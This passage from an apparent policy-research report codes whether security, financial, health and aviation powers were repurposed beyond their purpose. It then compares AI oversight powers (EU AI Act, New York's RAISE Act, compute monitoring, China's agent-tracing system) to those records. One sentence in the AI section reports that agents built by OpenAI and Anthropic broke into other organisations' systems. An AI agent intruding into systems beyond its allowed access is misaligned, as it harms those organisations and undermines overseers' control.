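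The coder should enter "not repurposed" against the text and "repurposed" against the political baseline, because ministers had presented the whole package as a response to the attacks of September 2001. Iceland's complaint still has some force, since Parliament passed a broad economic power inside an emergency terrorism bill when few members were thinking about banks. But the Treasury used the power much as the text allowed, so the better criticism is of how the power was granted.

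The law set useful limits on freezing orders. Parliament had to approve an order within 28 days, and any order expired after two years. The Treasury lifted the Icelandic order in June 2009, after eight months. It used the power again in 2016 against two Russians whom a public inquiry had found responsible for murdering Alexander Litvinenko in London, and few people objected. The Icelandic case has a severity score of 2 because the listing damaged Iceland's standing with foreign banks and suppliers during a financial crisis.

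### Tax records and immigration

Since 1976, American law has kept tax returns confidential except for purposes that Congress lists. Congress imposed the restriction after revelations that Nixon's White House had sought tax information about its opponents. For many years the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) encouraged unauthorised immigrants to file returns and assured them that immigration officers would not see the information.

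In April 2025 the Treasury agreed to give addresses from tax records to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Officials relied on an exception for non-tax criminal investigations, such as cases against people who ignore a deportation order. ICE asked about roughly 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied addresses for about 47,000. Critics doubted that ICE was planning criminal cases against so many people, since most deportations are civil proceedings.

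Courts have disagreed about the arrangement. One federal judge declined to block the agreement in May 2025, and an appeals court upheld that decision in February 2026. In a separate case, another judge halted the sharing in November 2025. She later found that the IRS had broken the law more than 42,000 times by releasing addresses when ICE had not properly supplied the address that the statute requires in each request.

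These rulings are compatible, because an agreement can be lawful even if officials break its conditions. The textual verdict on purpose is "disputed", because it depends on whether ICE really wanted the addresses for criminal cases. Under the political baseline, sharing them is clearly repurposing, because the IRS had promised the people concerned confidentiality. Severity is 3, because an address can lead to arrest and deportation. The harm can also reach people whose data is not shared, if they stop filing returns out of fear.

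### Bank transfers and a limit that held

After the attacks of 2001, the US Treasury secretly began subpoenaing records from SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between the world's banks. Newspapers revealed the programme in 2006. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement on the data in February 2010, and a revised version, the Terrorist Finance Tracking Programme agreement, took effect that August.

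The agreement lets the Treasury use the data only to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute terrorism and its financing. For every search, an analyst has to record evidence linking the subject to terrorism. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks each request for a new batch of data. Independent overseers, including one appointed by the EU, can watch searches as they happen and block them.

European and American officials have reviewed the programme together several times. At the time of the early reviews, analysts were running more than a thousand searches a month. The officials concluded in the published reviews that the Treasury had used the programme only for counter-terrorism. The overseers questioned some searches and blocked a few, generally because the search terms were too broad. On this evidence the purpose limit held, so the coder should enter "not repurposed" under both baselines.

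The evidence has gaps. The reviewers worked for governments that benefited from the results, and they relied on samples and classified briefings. In 2011 Europol's data protection supervisors complained that the Treasury's written requests were too vague to check properly. In 2013 press reports based on Edward Snowden's documents alleged that the National Security Agency was also collecting SWIFT data directly. The European Parliament called for the agreement to be suspended, but the European Commission accepted American assurances and kept it in force.

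If the allegation was true, officials had bypassed the agreement rather than repurposed it. A coder looking only at the agreement would record a success, though a bank customer in Europe might see little difference between bypassing and repurposing.

Section 44 also had a strict purpose limit, but it failed. One likely reason is that nobody independent could stop an improper search in the street, whereas an overseer could block a Treasury analyst's query. This compares only two powers, though, and a thousand desk searches a month are far easier to supervise than ten thousand on London's streets.

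### The tally

The table covers the seven powers that are documented in enough detail to code. It omits the student-debt and pilot cases, which are included in the count from the inventory. "Years" is the time from the grant of a power to its first disputed use.

| Power | Repurposed by the text? | By the political baseline? | Years | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret searches, section 213 | No | Yes, though officials gave mixed reasons | 5 at most | 2 |
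| Stop and search, section 44 | Yes | Yes | 5 | 1 or 2 |
| Military construction, 1982 | Disputed | Yes | 37 | 2 |
| Emergency economic powers, 1977 | Disputed | Yes | 47 | 2 |
| Asset freezing, 2001 | No | Yes | 7 | 2 |
| Tax records, 1976 rules | Disputed | Yes | 48 | 3 |
| Bank transfer data, 2010 | No | No | None in 16 | None |

Officials repurposed six of the seven powers (86%) by the political baseline. They repurposed only one (14%) by the textual baseline, or four (57%) if the disputed cases count. A court can usually enforce only the textual baseline, so a legislator who relies on a minister's assurance should pay more attention to the gap between the two columns than to either total, and should ask for the assurance to be written into the bill.

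Six of the seven powers were included because somebody objected to their use, and the seventh because its reviews make it a useful contrast, so these percentages don't estimate how often officials repurpose security and financial powers in general. The three disputed uses that took decades to appear all came under Trump, so they are not independent evidence.

The inventory gives some idea of the distortion. The seven powers were in force for a total of about 165 grant-years before a disputed use or, for the bank data, up to 2026. Six first repurposings in that time give a hazard of 0.036 a year and a ten-year risk of about 30%. The same calculation for the 136 emergency powers gave about 3%. The 30% is almost certainly too high, and the 3% is probably too low because nobody has looked closely at most of the powers presidents invoked.

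## The record of public-health and technical-safety powers

Health departments and aviation regulators look less likely than police forces or presidents to use a power beyond its original purpose. Specialists run them, their laws name particular dangers such as infection or collision, and the agencies have little obvious use for a political opponent's secrets. But this impression rests mainly on a lack of famous scandals, because nobody seems to have published an inventory of health or safety powers like the Brennan Center's list of emergency powers.

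A rough substitute is to pair each notorious case with a similar one that drew fewer complaints, such as the same power in a different outbreak or another country's version of the same app. This method is limited because audits, court rulings and press reports would reveal open misuse of the less controversial powers but probably not secret misuse.

### Expulsions under a quarantine law

A section of a 1944 US health law, now in Title 42 of the US Code, lets health officials bar people and goods from a country with a communicable disease if their arrival creates a serious danger of introducing it. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-Related Restrictions on Entry into the United States Under Title 42* (2023) describes the power as rarely invoked. The most notable earlier example is from 1929, when President Hoover used a predecessor law to restrict travel from certain countries during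 a meningitis outbreak.

On 20 March 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the section to have immigration officers expel people who reached the land borders without papers. Its stated aim was to prevent Covid outbreaks in crowded border facilities. Officers generally skipped asylum screening. The Migration Policy Institute's *Title 42 Postmortem* (2024) counts more than 2.96 million expulsions by May 2023, or 41% of encounters with migrants over the period. The number of people expelled was lower because some were expelled more than once, as migrants faced no formal penalty for trying again. Repeat crossers rose from 7% of Border Patrol encounters in fiscal 2019 to 27% in fiscal 2021.

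There is good evidence that migration was the real concern behind the Title 42 border order. Officials had floated the idea early in Donald Trump's first term, before Covid, and cabinet secretaries resisted because there was no health justification. Martin Cetron, who ran the CDC's quarantine division, told the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that his team did not draft the order and that it was "handed to us". He also recalled Stephen Miller, a senior White House adviser, speaking on calls about it. Cetron excused himself from the work, and the CDC's director, Robert Redfield, signed the order. Texas Public Radio (2021) cites an Associated Press report that Vice President Mike Pence had pressed Redfield to sign. Anne Schuchat, the CDC's deputy director, testified that most of the evidence did not support the policy, according to Roll Call's *Top CDC official says Title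 42 border policy came from outside* (2022).

Democrats led the subcommittee, and Redfield testified that he knew of no involvement by Miller. There was also a health argument for the order. In the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis's *Interview of Martin Cetron* (2022), Cetron agreed under questioning by a Republican lawyer that Covid spreads more easily in crowded settings without precautions, but he would not accept that closing the border was a sensible precaution when the virus was already widespread inside the country. Biden's administration defended the order in court several times and carried out more expulsions than Trump's had. Either the health case was stronger than Cetron thought, or any government with a busy border finds such a power hard to give up.

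Several courts ruled on the order without deciding what its purpose was. In March 2022 an appeals court held that the government could expel people under the 1944 law, but not to countries where they would face persecution or torture. That November a trial judge struck the order down as arbitrary, partly because the CDC had not explained why it had abandoned its practice of using less restrictive measures. By then the government was trying to end the order, but another judge had blocked that effort because the CDC had not invited public comment first. Twenty-four states eventually joined that case. In December the Supreme Court kept the order in force by five votes to four. Justice Neil Gorsuch objected that "the current border crisis is not a COVID crisis". The order lapsed with the public health emergency on 11 May 2023.

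A coder should mark this use "disputed" when comparing it with the law's text, because a dangerous disease did exist abroad and the law leaves officials to judge the danger. The code is "repurposed" when the use is compared with the political baseline of quarantine. Severity is 3 because officers sent some people back to serious danger.

In 2026 officials used the same power for a purpose much closer to the original one. During an Ebola outbreak, CDC's *Order* (2026) barred foreign nationals who had been in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days. Ebola symptoms can take 21 days to appear, so the test concerned exposure rather than immigration papers. The CDC renewed the order about once a month, most recently on 11 October. A separate rule extended the ban to permanent residents for six months, according to KFF's *New Ebola Quarantine Rule Bars Entry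 of Noncitizens* (2026).

Human Rights First (2026) accused the CDC of weaponising Title 42 again, and argued that sound health policy depends on risk rather than nationality. The criticism has some force, because Cetron recalled that during the West African Ebola outbreak a decade earlier, health staff monitored travellers from the three affected countries, about 35,000 a year, rather than banning them. But a ban can be excessive and still be meant for its stated purpose, so this case is better coded as "not repurposed", with a note that critics disagree.

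If we count 1929, 2020 and 2026 as the three notable uses of the health power, one of the three strayed from its purpose. If we count each time officials turned someone away, nearly all of them did. The government could also restrict asylum without the health power. In January 2025 Trump closed the border to most asylum seekers with a proclamation that relied on immigration law and the constitution, which suggests that P(B | no A) was well above zero here too.

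### The eviction ban

A neighbouring section of the 1944 law lets the CDC make regulations it judges necessary to stop disease spreading between states. The section lists inspection, fumigation, disinfection, pest extermination and "other measures". Officials had mostly used it to quarantine infected people and ban animals that carry disease. In 1975, for example, they banned small turtles because of salmonella.

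In March 2020 Congress banned evictions from some federally supported housing for 120 days. After that ban lapsed, the CDC imposed its own in September, covering tenants nationwide who declared financial need. Landlords who violated it risked a fine of up to $250,000 and a year in jail. Congress extended the CDC's ban by a month, and the CDC then extended it three times. It expired on 31 July 2021, but three days later the CDC reinstated it for counties with high COVID-19 transmission. In *Alabama Assn. of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Servs.* (2021), six of the nine Supreme Court justices sided with the landlords.

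The majority thought the link to disease was too remote, because it depended on evicted tenants moving to another state while infected. They also saw no limit to the CDC's reading of the law, and asked whether the agency could order free grocery deliveries or free internet access on the same basis. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, pointed out that in 1920 New York's health department had forbidden landlords to remove tenants with influenza without its permission. He also cited testimony from a drafter of the 1944 law that its list of measures was there to authorise inspections and similar steps, which Breyer took to mean that the list did not restrict the broader power. He added that Congress had named the section when it extended the ban.

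As with the tariffs under the emergency economic powers, the argument was mostly about the instrument. Fighting Covid was plainly within the section's purpose, but the CDC was probably partly doing that and partly continuing a relief programme that Congress had let expire, so "disputed" is the right code against both baselines. Severity is 2 for landlords of modest means who lost months of rent, though between 6 and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction stood to gain.

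### Police and contact-tracing records

Singapore's TraceTogether system recorded which phones and tokens had been close to each other. Nearly 80% of residents were using it by early 2021, according to CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*. The opposition MP Sylvia Lim (2021) recalled in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* that, from at least mid-2020, several ministers had given blanket assurances that only contact tracers would use the data.

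On 4 January 2021 a member of parliament asked whether the police could obtain TraceTogether data. Desmond Tan, a junior home affairs minister, replied that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code let them obtain any data for a criminal investigation (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, 2021). The minister in charge of the system said he had forgotten about the code when he gave his assurance about how the data would be used. A month later, Tan told MPs in his speech on the *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021) that the police had asked for the data once, after a murder in May 2020. They had found nothing useful because the suspect's phone did not have the app.

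Parliament then allowed police access only for seven kinds of crime, including terrorism, murder and rape. Ministers must return to parliament to add to the list. Officials who break the rules face a maximum penalty of a S$20,000 fine and two years in prison, according to South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*. Tan acknowledged a small gap, because it isn't feasible to separate the data used for each offence when a court tries a serious offence and a lesser one together.

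The coder has to record this law both as a stronger safeguard than the Criminal Procedure Code, which covered every offence, and as authorisation of a new purpose compared with what ministers had promised. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) confirms that the government had deleted the contact-tracing data by 1 February 2024, except for the data in the murder case. The police will keep that data indefinitely in case of a legal challenge, although Tan had told parliament that they got nothing useful from it.

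Western Australia had a similar problem with SafeWA, an app that people used to check in at shops and other venues. The state launched it in November 2020 and told the public that it was only for contact tracing. In March 2021 the state's auditor asked who had used the data, and the health department revealed that police had demanded it under an ordinary investigation law. The auditor counted three successful requests, according to ZDNet's *Auditor finds WA Police accessed SafeWA data 3 times*, while ZDNet's *WA Health* puts the number of requests at six. The premier told parliament about two occasions. iTnews' *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data* reports that he had asked the police to stop and they refused. In June the government rushed through a law barring police from the data.

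An official told the Parliament of Western Australia (2023) that the police access had been "a lawful and authorised use" at the time, which was correct as a matter of law. Both systems are therefore coded "not repurposed" against the text of the law and "repurposed" against the political baseline, with a severity of 1. The share of secondary use was tiny, but a single order for check-in data can cover everyone who visited a venue that day, so counting requests understates how many people were affected.

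Australia's federal government had avoided this with its own app, COVIDSafe. In May 2020, within weeks of the launch, parliament made it a crime to use the app's data for almost anything except contact tracing, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The inspector who oversees the intelligence agencies reported that they had incidentally collected some of the data, but found no evidence that anyone had decrypted or used it. The law may have prevented other uses of the data. But COVIDSafe also worked badly, finding only 17 contacts that human tracers had missed, so detectives may have had little interest in its data.

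### Records that no agency held

In April 2020 Apple and Google announced a four-step system for warning people about exposure to Covid without keeping a central record of contacts.

1. Each phone created a new random key every day. From that key it calculated a series of identifiers, which it broadcast by Bluetooth and changed every ten to twenty minutes.
2. Other phones nearby stored the identifiers they received for about two weeks.
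3. A user who tested positive could choose to upload the daily keys from the days when they might have been infectious.
4. Every phone downloaded those keys, recalculated the identifiers and looked for matches in its own store. If it found one, it warned its owner.

A health authority's server therefore held only the random keys of people who had tested positive and agreed to share them. Police with a court order could have seized the whole server without learning who had met whom. TraceTogether also kept records of contacts on the user's phone until a tracer asked for them, but the Singaporean government could convert the app's identifiers into names and phone numbers.

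Germany allows an unusually good comparison because it used both kinds of system. Its official Corona-Warn-App used the Apple and Google design. Many restaurants and bars used a private app called Luca, which sent encrypted check-in records to a central store. Reading the records required keys from both the venue and the local health office. Federal law had barred any use except contact tracing since November 2020. A year later a man died after a fall outside a bar in Mainz, and the police asked the health office for the names of other guests. The office and the bar co-operated, and officers contacted 21 possible witnesses. The prosecutors apologised when journalists found out.

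The country, the police and the legal ban were much the same for both apps, but officials got data from only one. Mainz is a single case, and detectives looking for witnesses would naturally prefer check-ins at a named bar to anonymous Bluetooth contacts. Still, it is fairly strong evidence that the apps' design mattered, because neither the ban nor the encryption protected the data once the people holding the keys wanted to help.

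The Apple and Google design deprived epidemiologists of information about where people caught the virus. It also let the two companies decide what health departments could do. In April 2021 they blocked an update to the English app that would have asked infected users to share the venues they had visited. Researchers also found that Android phones were writing some of the data to logs that other preinstalled apps could read, though there is no sign that anyone exploited this. The design's main advantage over a legal promise is that nobody collects the contacts, so a later government can't open up old records by repealing a law.

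### News helicopters over Ferguson

On 12 August 2014, three days after a police officer shot and killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closed 37 square miles of low-level airspace over the protests. The FAA uses such temporary restrictions to keep aircraft away from hazards. St Louis County police had asked for this one, saying someone had fired at their helicopter.

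The Associated Press obtained recordings of FAA phone calls under freedom of information law. In one call, an FAA manager said of the police, "They finally admitted it really was to keep the media out". Another said that the police did not mind commercial flights passing through all day. The FAA had no type of restriction that applied only to the press, so staff reworded the notice to let airliners use the nearby airport while still excluding news helicopters. The police maintained that the restriction was for safety, but their helicopter was undamaged and they could not produce a report of the shooting.

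The restriction lasted about ten days. It counts as repurposing under both baselines, with a severity of 2 because it kept cameras away from a police operation that had already drawn complaints of abuse. The FAA used its power for a purpose that came from the police, even though its staff understood what was happening. Anyone who read only the published notice would have coded the restriction as an ordinary safety measure.

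### Weapons inspectors in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council created UNSCOM to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It depended on governments for experts, equipment and intelligence. Because Iraq was hiding material, inspectors, with help from the United States, Britain and Israel, began intercepting the communications of Iraq's security services. This interception was arguably still part of the search for weapons.

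In March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had for about three years used equipment hidden in UNSCOM's remote camera system to listen to the Iraqi military, without telling UNSCOM. American officials argued that the eavesdropping helped the inspections. But Scott Ritter, a former inspector, and several journalists linked intelligence gathered through UNSCOM to the air strikes of December 1998, many of which hit the security forces around Saddam Hussein. UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, denied that he had let any country use the commission for spying.

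Under both baselines, this counts as repurposing by a new user about five years after the grant, with a severity of 3. The inspectors left just before the strikes, and Iraq then had no UN weapons inspections of this kind for almost four years. The successor body put its inspectors on the UN's payroll, and its head, Hans Blix, insisted that inspectors should receive intelligence but not supply it.

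The standard agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from the early 1970s, lets it inspect nuclear sites only to check that governments aren't diverting material to weapons. The agency has safeguards agreements with more than 180 states and carries out about 3,000 inspections and other checks a year. Iran has accused it of passing information about Iranian nuclear scientists to Israel, and suspended co-operation after the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025. The agency denies the accusation, and no independent body has confirmed it. The coder should enter "not repurposed" with low confidence, because a leak of this kind would be secret.

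The legal text doesn't explain the difference, since both sets of inspectors had a narrow purpose. A more likely explanation is that the IAEA depends on long-term consent. If it lost the trust of a few dozen governments, it would lose most of its access. Iraq admitted UNSCOM under sanctions and the threat of force, so the countries that lent staff to the commission had less reason to worry about Iraq's trust.

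### Accident investigators

Under international aviation rules, the sole objective of an air-accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. This is because pilots and mechanics are more likely to admit mistakes if their words won't be used to convict them. Records of what they say are some of the most useful that any safety body holds, and police, insurers and bereaved families all have good reasons to want them.

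Courts have enforced the rule unevenly. In the United States, a statute keeps the reports of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) out of lawsuits for damages, but courts admit the factual material that investigators collect. England's Court of Appeal went further in 2014 and let a dead passenger's family rely on an official report in a claim against the pilot of a vintage biplane. After a jet crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015 and killed eleven people, the High Court ordered investigators to give cockpit film to the police but refused to release the pilot's interviews. A jury later acquitted the pilot of manslaughter.

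The courts have protected what people told investigators more firmly than the physical evidence or the published findings. This distinction is reasonable, because witnesses would be more likely to stop talking if their statements were used elsewhere, while wreckage can be examined either way. A coder could classify the use of reports in civil suits as "disputed", because the new users are mostly litigants rather than officials.

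Confidential safety reports have fared better. In the 1970s the FAA asked pilots to report their own errors and near misses, but few pilots trusted the agency because it could also suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, has collected the reports and removed names before sharing them. The FAA has agreed not to use them for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed who sent one. That is an excellent record of protecting individual reports, but for estimating how often powers are repurposed, it counts as only one system observed over fifty years.

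### Pressure on regulators since 2024

The clearest recent example involves broadcasting, where American law requires the Federal Communications Commission to license stations in the public interest but forbids it to censor them. In September 2025 the comedian Jimmy Kimmel made remarks about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The commission's chair, Brendan Carr, responded on a podcast that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way" and mentioned the licences of local stations. ABC suspended Kimmel's show within hours and brought it back the next week.

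The commission revoked nothing, so this case would not count as repurposing on the coding sheet, though the threat may have had its intended effect. Two large owners of local stations had also decided to drop the show, and one of them needed the commission's approval for a merger, so nobody outside the companies can tell how much Carr's remarks mattered. The sheet needs an extra stage, "threatened", between "proposed" and "used", with a note of whether the target gave way. Without it, a regulator that gets its way through implied threats will appear to repurpose its powers less often than one that uses them openly.

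Democrats' appointees have mixed politics with licensing too. In October 2024 the California Coastal Commission, which protects the shoreline, voted six to four against a military plan for more SpaceX launches, though the vote did not stop them. Several commissioners mentioned Elon Musk's political statements. Others raised ordinary objections about whether the company was using military status to avoid a permit, so the purpose was mixed.

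A year later the FAA banned civilian drones within 15 nautical miles of a point in Chicago for up to twelve days. The Department of Homeland Security had requested the ban during an immigration crackdown, citing threats to its officers. Journalists and civil liberties groups suspected that the aim was to prevent filming, as it had been in Ferguson in 2014. Without recorded calls like those from Ferguson, a coder can only classify the repurposing as "feared".

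Some safety officials did resist. After an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, Trump suggested the next day that diversity hiring policies were to blame. The NTSB kept to its usual procedure, even though the White House removed its vice-chair that May. A year after the crash, the NTSB found the FAA mostly responsible for placing a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path.

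Resistance was less effective where one person could be replaced. The CDC's director, Susan Monarez, lost her job in August 2025. She testified that she had refused to approve vaccine recommendations in advance, which the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., denied. This was not a repurposing, because the dispute was about how to use a power for its own purpose. But it ended like Cetron's refusal to work on the border order, since the administration could turn to someone else. The NTSB's members decide by vote after a published investigation, so the outcome depends less on one person's willingness to resist.

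### Less useful or less noticed?

The table codes twelve powers and data systems. It leaves out broadcasting licences and the other recent disputes, in which the new purpose was only threatened, mixed or suspected.

| Power or system | Repurposed by the text? | By the political baseline? | Years | Severity | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry bans, 1944 | Disputed | Yes | 76 | 3 | Published orders and testimony |
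| Disease-control rules, 1944 | Disputed | Disputed | 76 | 2 | Published orders |
| TraceTogether, 2020 | No | Yes | Under 1 | 1 | A question in parliament |
| SafeWA, 2020 | No | Yes | Under 1 | 1 | A state auditor |
| Luca check-ins, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Under 1 | 1 | Journalists |
| COVIDSafe, 2020 | No | No | None in 2 | None | An intelligence inspector |
| Corona-Warn-App, 2020 | No | No | None in 3 | None | Published code |
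| Flight restrictions, 1958 | Yes | Yes | 56 at most | 2 | Recorded phone calls |
| UNSCOM inspections, 1991 | Yes | Yes | 5 | 3 | Journalists |
| IAEA safeguards, early 1970s | No | No | None proven | None | No confirmed leak |
| Accident investigations, 1951 | Disputed | Disputed | 63 at most | 1 or 2 | Court rulings |
| Confidential flight reports, 1976 | No | No | None in 50 | None | NASA's own account |

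Judged against the political baseline, six of the twelve powers (50%) were repurposed, compared with six of seven (86%) among the security and financial powers. The gap comes mostly from how many quiet powers each table includes. Excluding the transatlantic bank-data agreement leaves six of six security and financial powers repurposed. Excluding the four quiet systems and accident investigations leaves six of seven health and safety powers, with the seventh disputed. The two classes therefore hardly differ among notorious cases. Health and safety agencies may still have the lower true rate, because they probably hold many more dull powers that nobody has listed.

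If they do, one explanation is that their powers are less useful for other purposes. The German apps support this, since police took the records that could help them and left alone the system that had none. But usefulness can change quickly. The 1944 entry power was of little use to immigration officials until a pandemic gave them a justification, after which they used it almost three million times. All the health cases in the table date from that same pandemic, so the number of emergencies a power has been through may be a better measure of exposure than the number of years. Coders judging political value should ask who would want the power in a crisis as well as in an ordinary year.

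Some powers keep their original purpose because they have little use for anything else, but that is not the only reason. Accident investigators collect evidence that is extremely useful to prosecutors, yet courts and professional bodies have kept the most sensitive part of it largely protected.

The other explanation is that people notice less. The Ferguson case came to light because the FAA happened to record its calls, the SafeWA case because an auditor asked, and the UNSCOM case because insiders talked to reporters years later. It seems unlikely that these were the only such cases. Researchers could estimate how many they are missing by borrowing a method that biologists use to count fish. If two groups search the same set of powers independently, the total number of repurposed powers is roughly

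total = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

Suppose journalists find 10 cases of repurposing among a country's safety powers, auditors find 12, and 4 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 10 × 12 / 4 = 30. The two groups together found 18, so about 12 remain hidden. If the same method estimated almost no hidden cases among police powers, the safety agencies' better record would partly reflect weaker scrutiny. The estimate will be too low if auditors get their leads from newspapers, because the lists will then overlap more than they would if the searches were independent.

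Nobody seems to have tried this for granted powers. A simpler test would be to draw two hundred FAA flight restrictions at random, request the phone recordings and correspondence behind each, and count how many had a purpose missing from the published notice. If none did, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate would be about 1.5%, and the Ferguson restriction would look like a rare lapse. Finding even five more cases would suggest that technical regulators have a good reputation partly because hardly anyone checks.

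## Which past powers AI oversight bodies resemble

AI oversight bodies have almost no track record. The European Commission, which has some of the strongest powers over advanced models, had held them for only four months by December 2026. Even if it had repurposed none of them in that time, this would be compatible with almost any underlying rate of repurposing. Estimates therefore have to rely on the records of older powers, and different parts of an AI body's work resemble different older powers.

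### Powers in force and powers proposed

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate the models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act, which grants these powers, directs many of them at "systemic risk". It defines that risk to include harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so a coder who took the baseline from the Act's text would find few uses outside that baseline.

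During the summer, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. The European Commission's AI Office judged the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 4 December, Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) relayed a report that both companies could expect investigations. Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act doesn't apply because it exempts research, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Even if they are right, a coder should not record a repurposing, because the Commission's aim was still to control dangerous models.

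From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or risk fines. An office inside the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models, but their governments set them up to work by agreement with companies and gave them no power to compel access.

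Other powers are still proposals. Under a licensing system like the one ControlAI wants, a company would need permission to develop or release the most capable models. Compute monitoring would track the specialised chips used to train those models, for example by requiring cloud companies to check who rents the chips and report very large training runs. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for foreign customers.

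The US has already had a simpler form of compute monitoring. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ calculations. Critics called this a misuse of a law for securing military supplies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and officials later threatened to use the same act against Anthropic. Biden's order belongs on a list of AI-related repurposings, even though many people who worry about repurposed powers would have welcomed it.

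### The working parts

We can judge which past powers an AI body resembles by looking at what each of its powers lets officials do, and how secret, discretionary and closely reviewed that power is. The body's name is little help. The table gives a rough answer for each power, though the details of the proposals could still change.

| Power | What officials gain | Secrecy | Discretion | Outside review | Closest past powers |
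|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU evaluation and restriction | Access to models, a veto on sales, fines | The company knows, the public may not | Wide | EU courts, afterwards | Disease-control rules, flight restrictions |
| New York incident reports | Compulsory reports, fines | The company knows, the public may not | Fairly narrow | State courts | Accident investigation |
| Illinois audits | An outsider's findings | Low for the company | Fairly narrow | The auditor | Overseers of bank-transfer data |
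| Testing institutes | Access by consent | High for the public | Wide | Little | Nuclear and weapons inspections |
| Licensing (proposed) | A veto before release | Depends on the law | Probably wide | Probably courts | Broadcasting and export licences |
| Compute monitoring (proposed) | Records of chips and customers | High | Depends on the law | Unclear | Data retention |
| Agent tracing (China) | The name behind an AI agent | High | Set by other laws | Weak | Phone records, identity registers |

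New York's incident reports, like air-accident investigations, are meant to help people learn from failures. But aviation's confidential reporting scheme depends on pilots reporting to NASA, which can't punish them. New York's law combines reporting with fines, so it looks more like the FAA's earlier scheme, which pilots distrusted. Unlike those pilots, companies can't refuse to report, but they can have lawyers write the reports.

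Compute monitoring resembles data retention because private companies would hold the records. Tax offices, police forces and people suing AI companies might ask cloud providers for them, much as outside bodies approached Australian phone companies. Compute monitoring would affect far fewer people, since only a few customers train very large models. But the records would be commercially valuable, because a company's rivals could use them to learn when its next model was due. One protection would be to collect only the total computing power each customer used above a high threshold, and to delete the rest.

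A licensing body would have a veto and a continuing relationship with the companies it licensed. It could put pressure on them without refusing a licence, as in the dispute over Jimmy Kimmel.

The testing institutes could come to resemble either the IAEA's nuclear inspectors or the UN's inspectors in Iraq. Like the IAEA, they need continuing consent, and a developer that suspected them of passing on secrets could stop co-operating. But an institute that tests whether a model can hack into networks may discover weaknesses that intelligence agencies would like to use. American intelligence exploited the UN's inspectors, who relied on staff lent by governments. The EU could also be tempted to borrow experts, because its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

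One body can belong to several reference classes. The Commission can inspect, demand documents, restrict sales and impose fines, and each of these powers needs its own estimate. A single repurposing rate for "AI regulators" would combine powers as different as requesting a safety report and ordering a model's withdrawal.

### Tracing AI agents in China

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes a Chinese identity system that links AI agents to the people responsible for them. It presents the design as a way to hold people accountable without showing their names to every website their agents visit. Several of the paper's authors work for the institutions that run the system. The public launch was scheduled for the third quarter of 2026.

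1. A person proves their identity once to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry keeps the name and gives a second agency, the State Information Center, only a reference number.
2. The State Information Center connects that number to each of the person's agents, but doesn't learn the name.
3. To trace an agent, a legal authority orders the State Information Center to disclose the number, and then orders the ministry to disclose whose number it is.

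Neither agency can identify an agent's owner alone, so a leak from one does limited damage. But a state that can compel both can trace anyone in the system. No technical control blocks an improper order, and the system doesn't notify the person traced. Linking an agent is voluntary under present law, though the paper predicts that pressure to do it will grow as more services require it. Sylvanus Vivian hoped for a similar effect when he designed Britain's wartime identity card.

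The system also works a little like a licence. The State Information Center can revoke credentials at the request of authorised government agencies, which cuts off a person's agents from services that require them. According to the paper, it is not settled which agencies may ask or how someone could appeal.

The authors want any function creep in tracing to be "detectable and reversible". They propose an independent oversight body with enforcement power, regular reviews with expiry dates for the scope of tracing, and published tracing statistics. The deployed system includes none of these.

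The design's main protection makes detection difficult. Each agency may log its own half of a trace, but anyone who could combine the logs could also identify people. The paper concludes that full auditing and strong privacy partly conflict. For measuring creep, the conflict may be less serious than the paper suggests. The State Information Center's log can include the legal authorisation cited for each trace, so an auditor could count traces by stated purpose without seeing any names. That would give a secondary-use share if the stated purposes were the real ones. They may not be, as with the Ferguson flight restriction, so the auditor would also need to check a random sample of case files, which do contain names.

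An expiry date can narrow future tracing, but officials will still know the names they have already learned. The oversight body would also need a fixed baseline, such as a list of the crimes that justified tracing at launch. Otherwise, it could treat each change in the law as the new definition of normal use.

The plans for publishing data are partly adequate. The number of traces may be reported as a range, such as "fewer than" some figure, and some government data will be withheld. But the plans rule out treating a low number, or even zero, as proof of success, since it could mean that few people use the system.

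### Chip licences and a share of revenue

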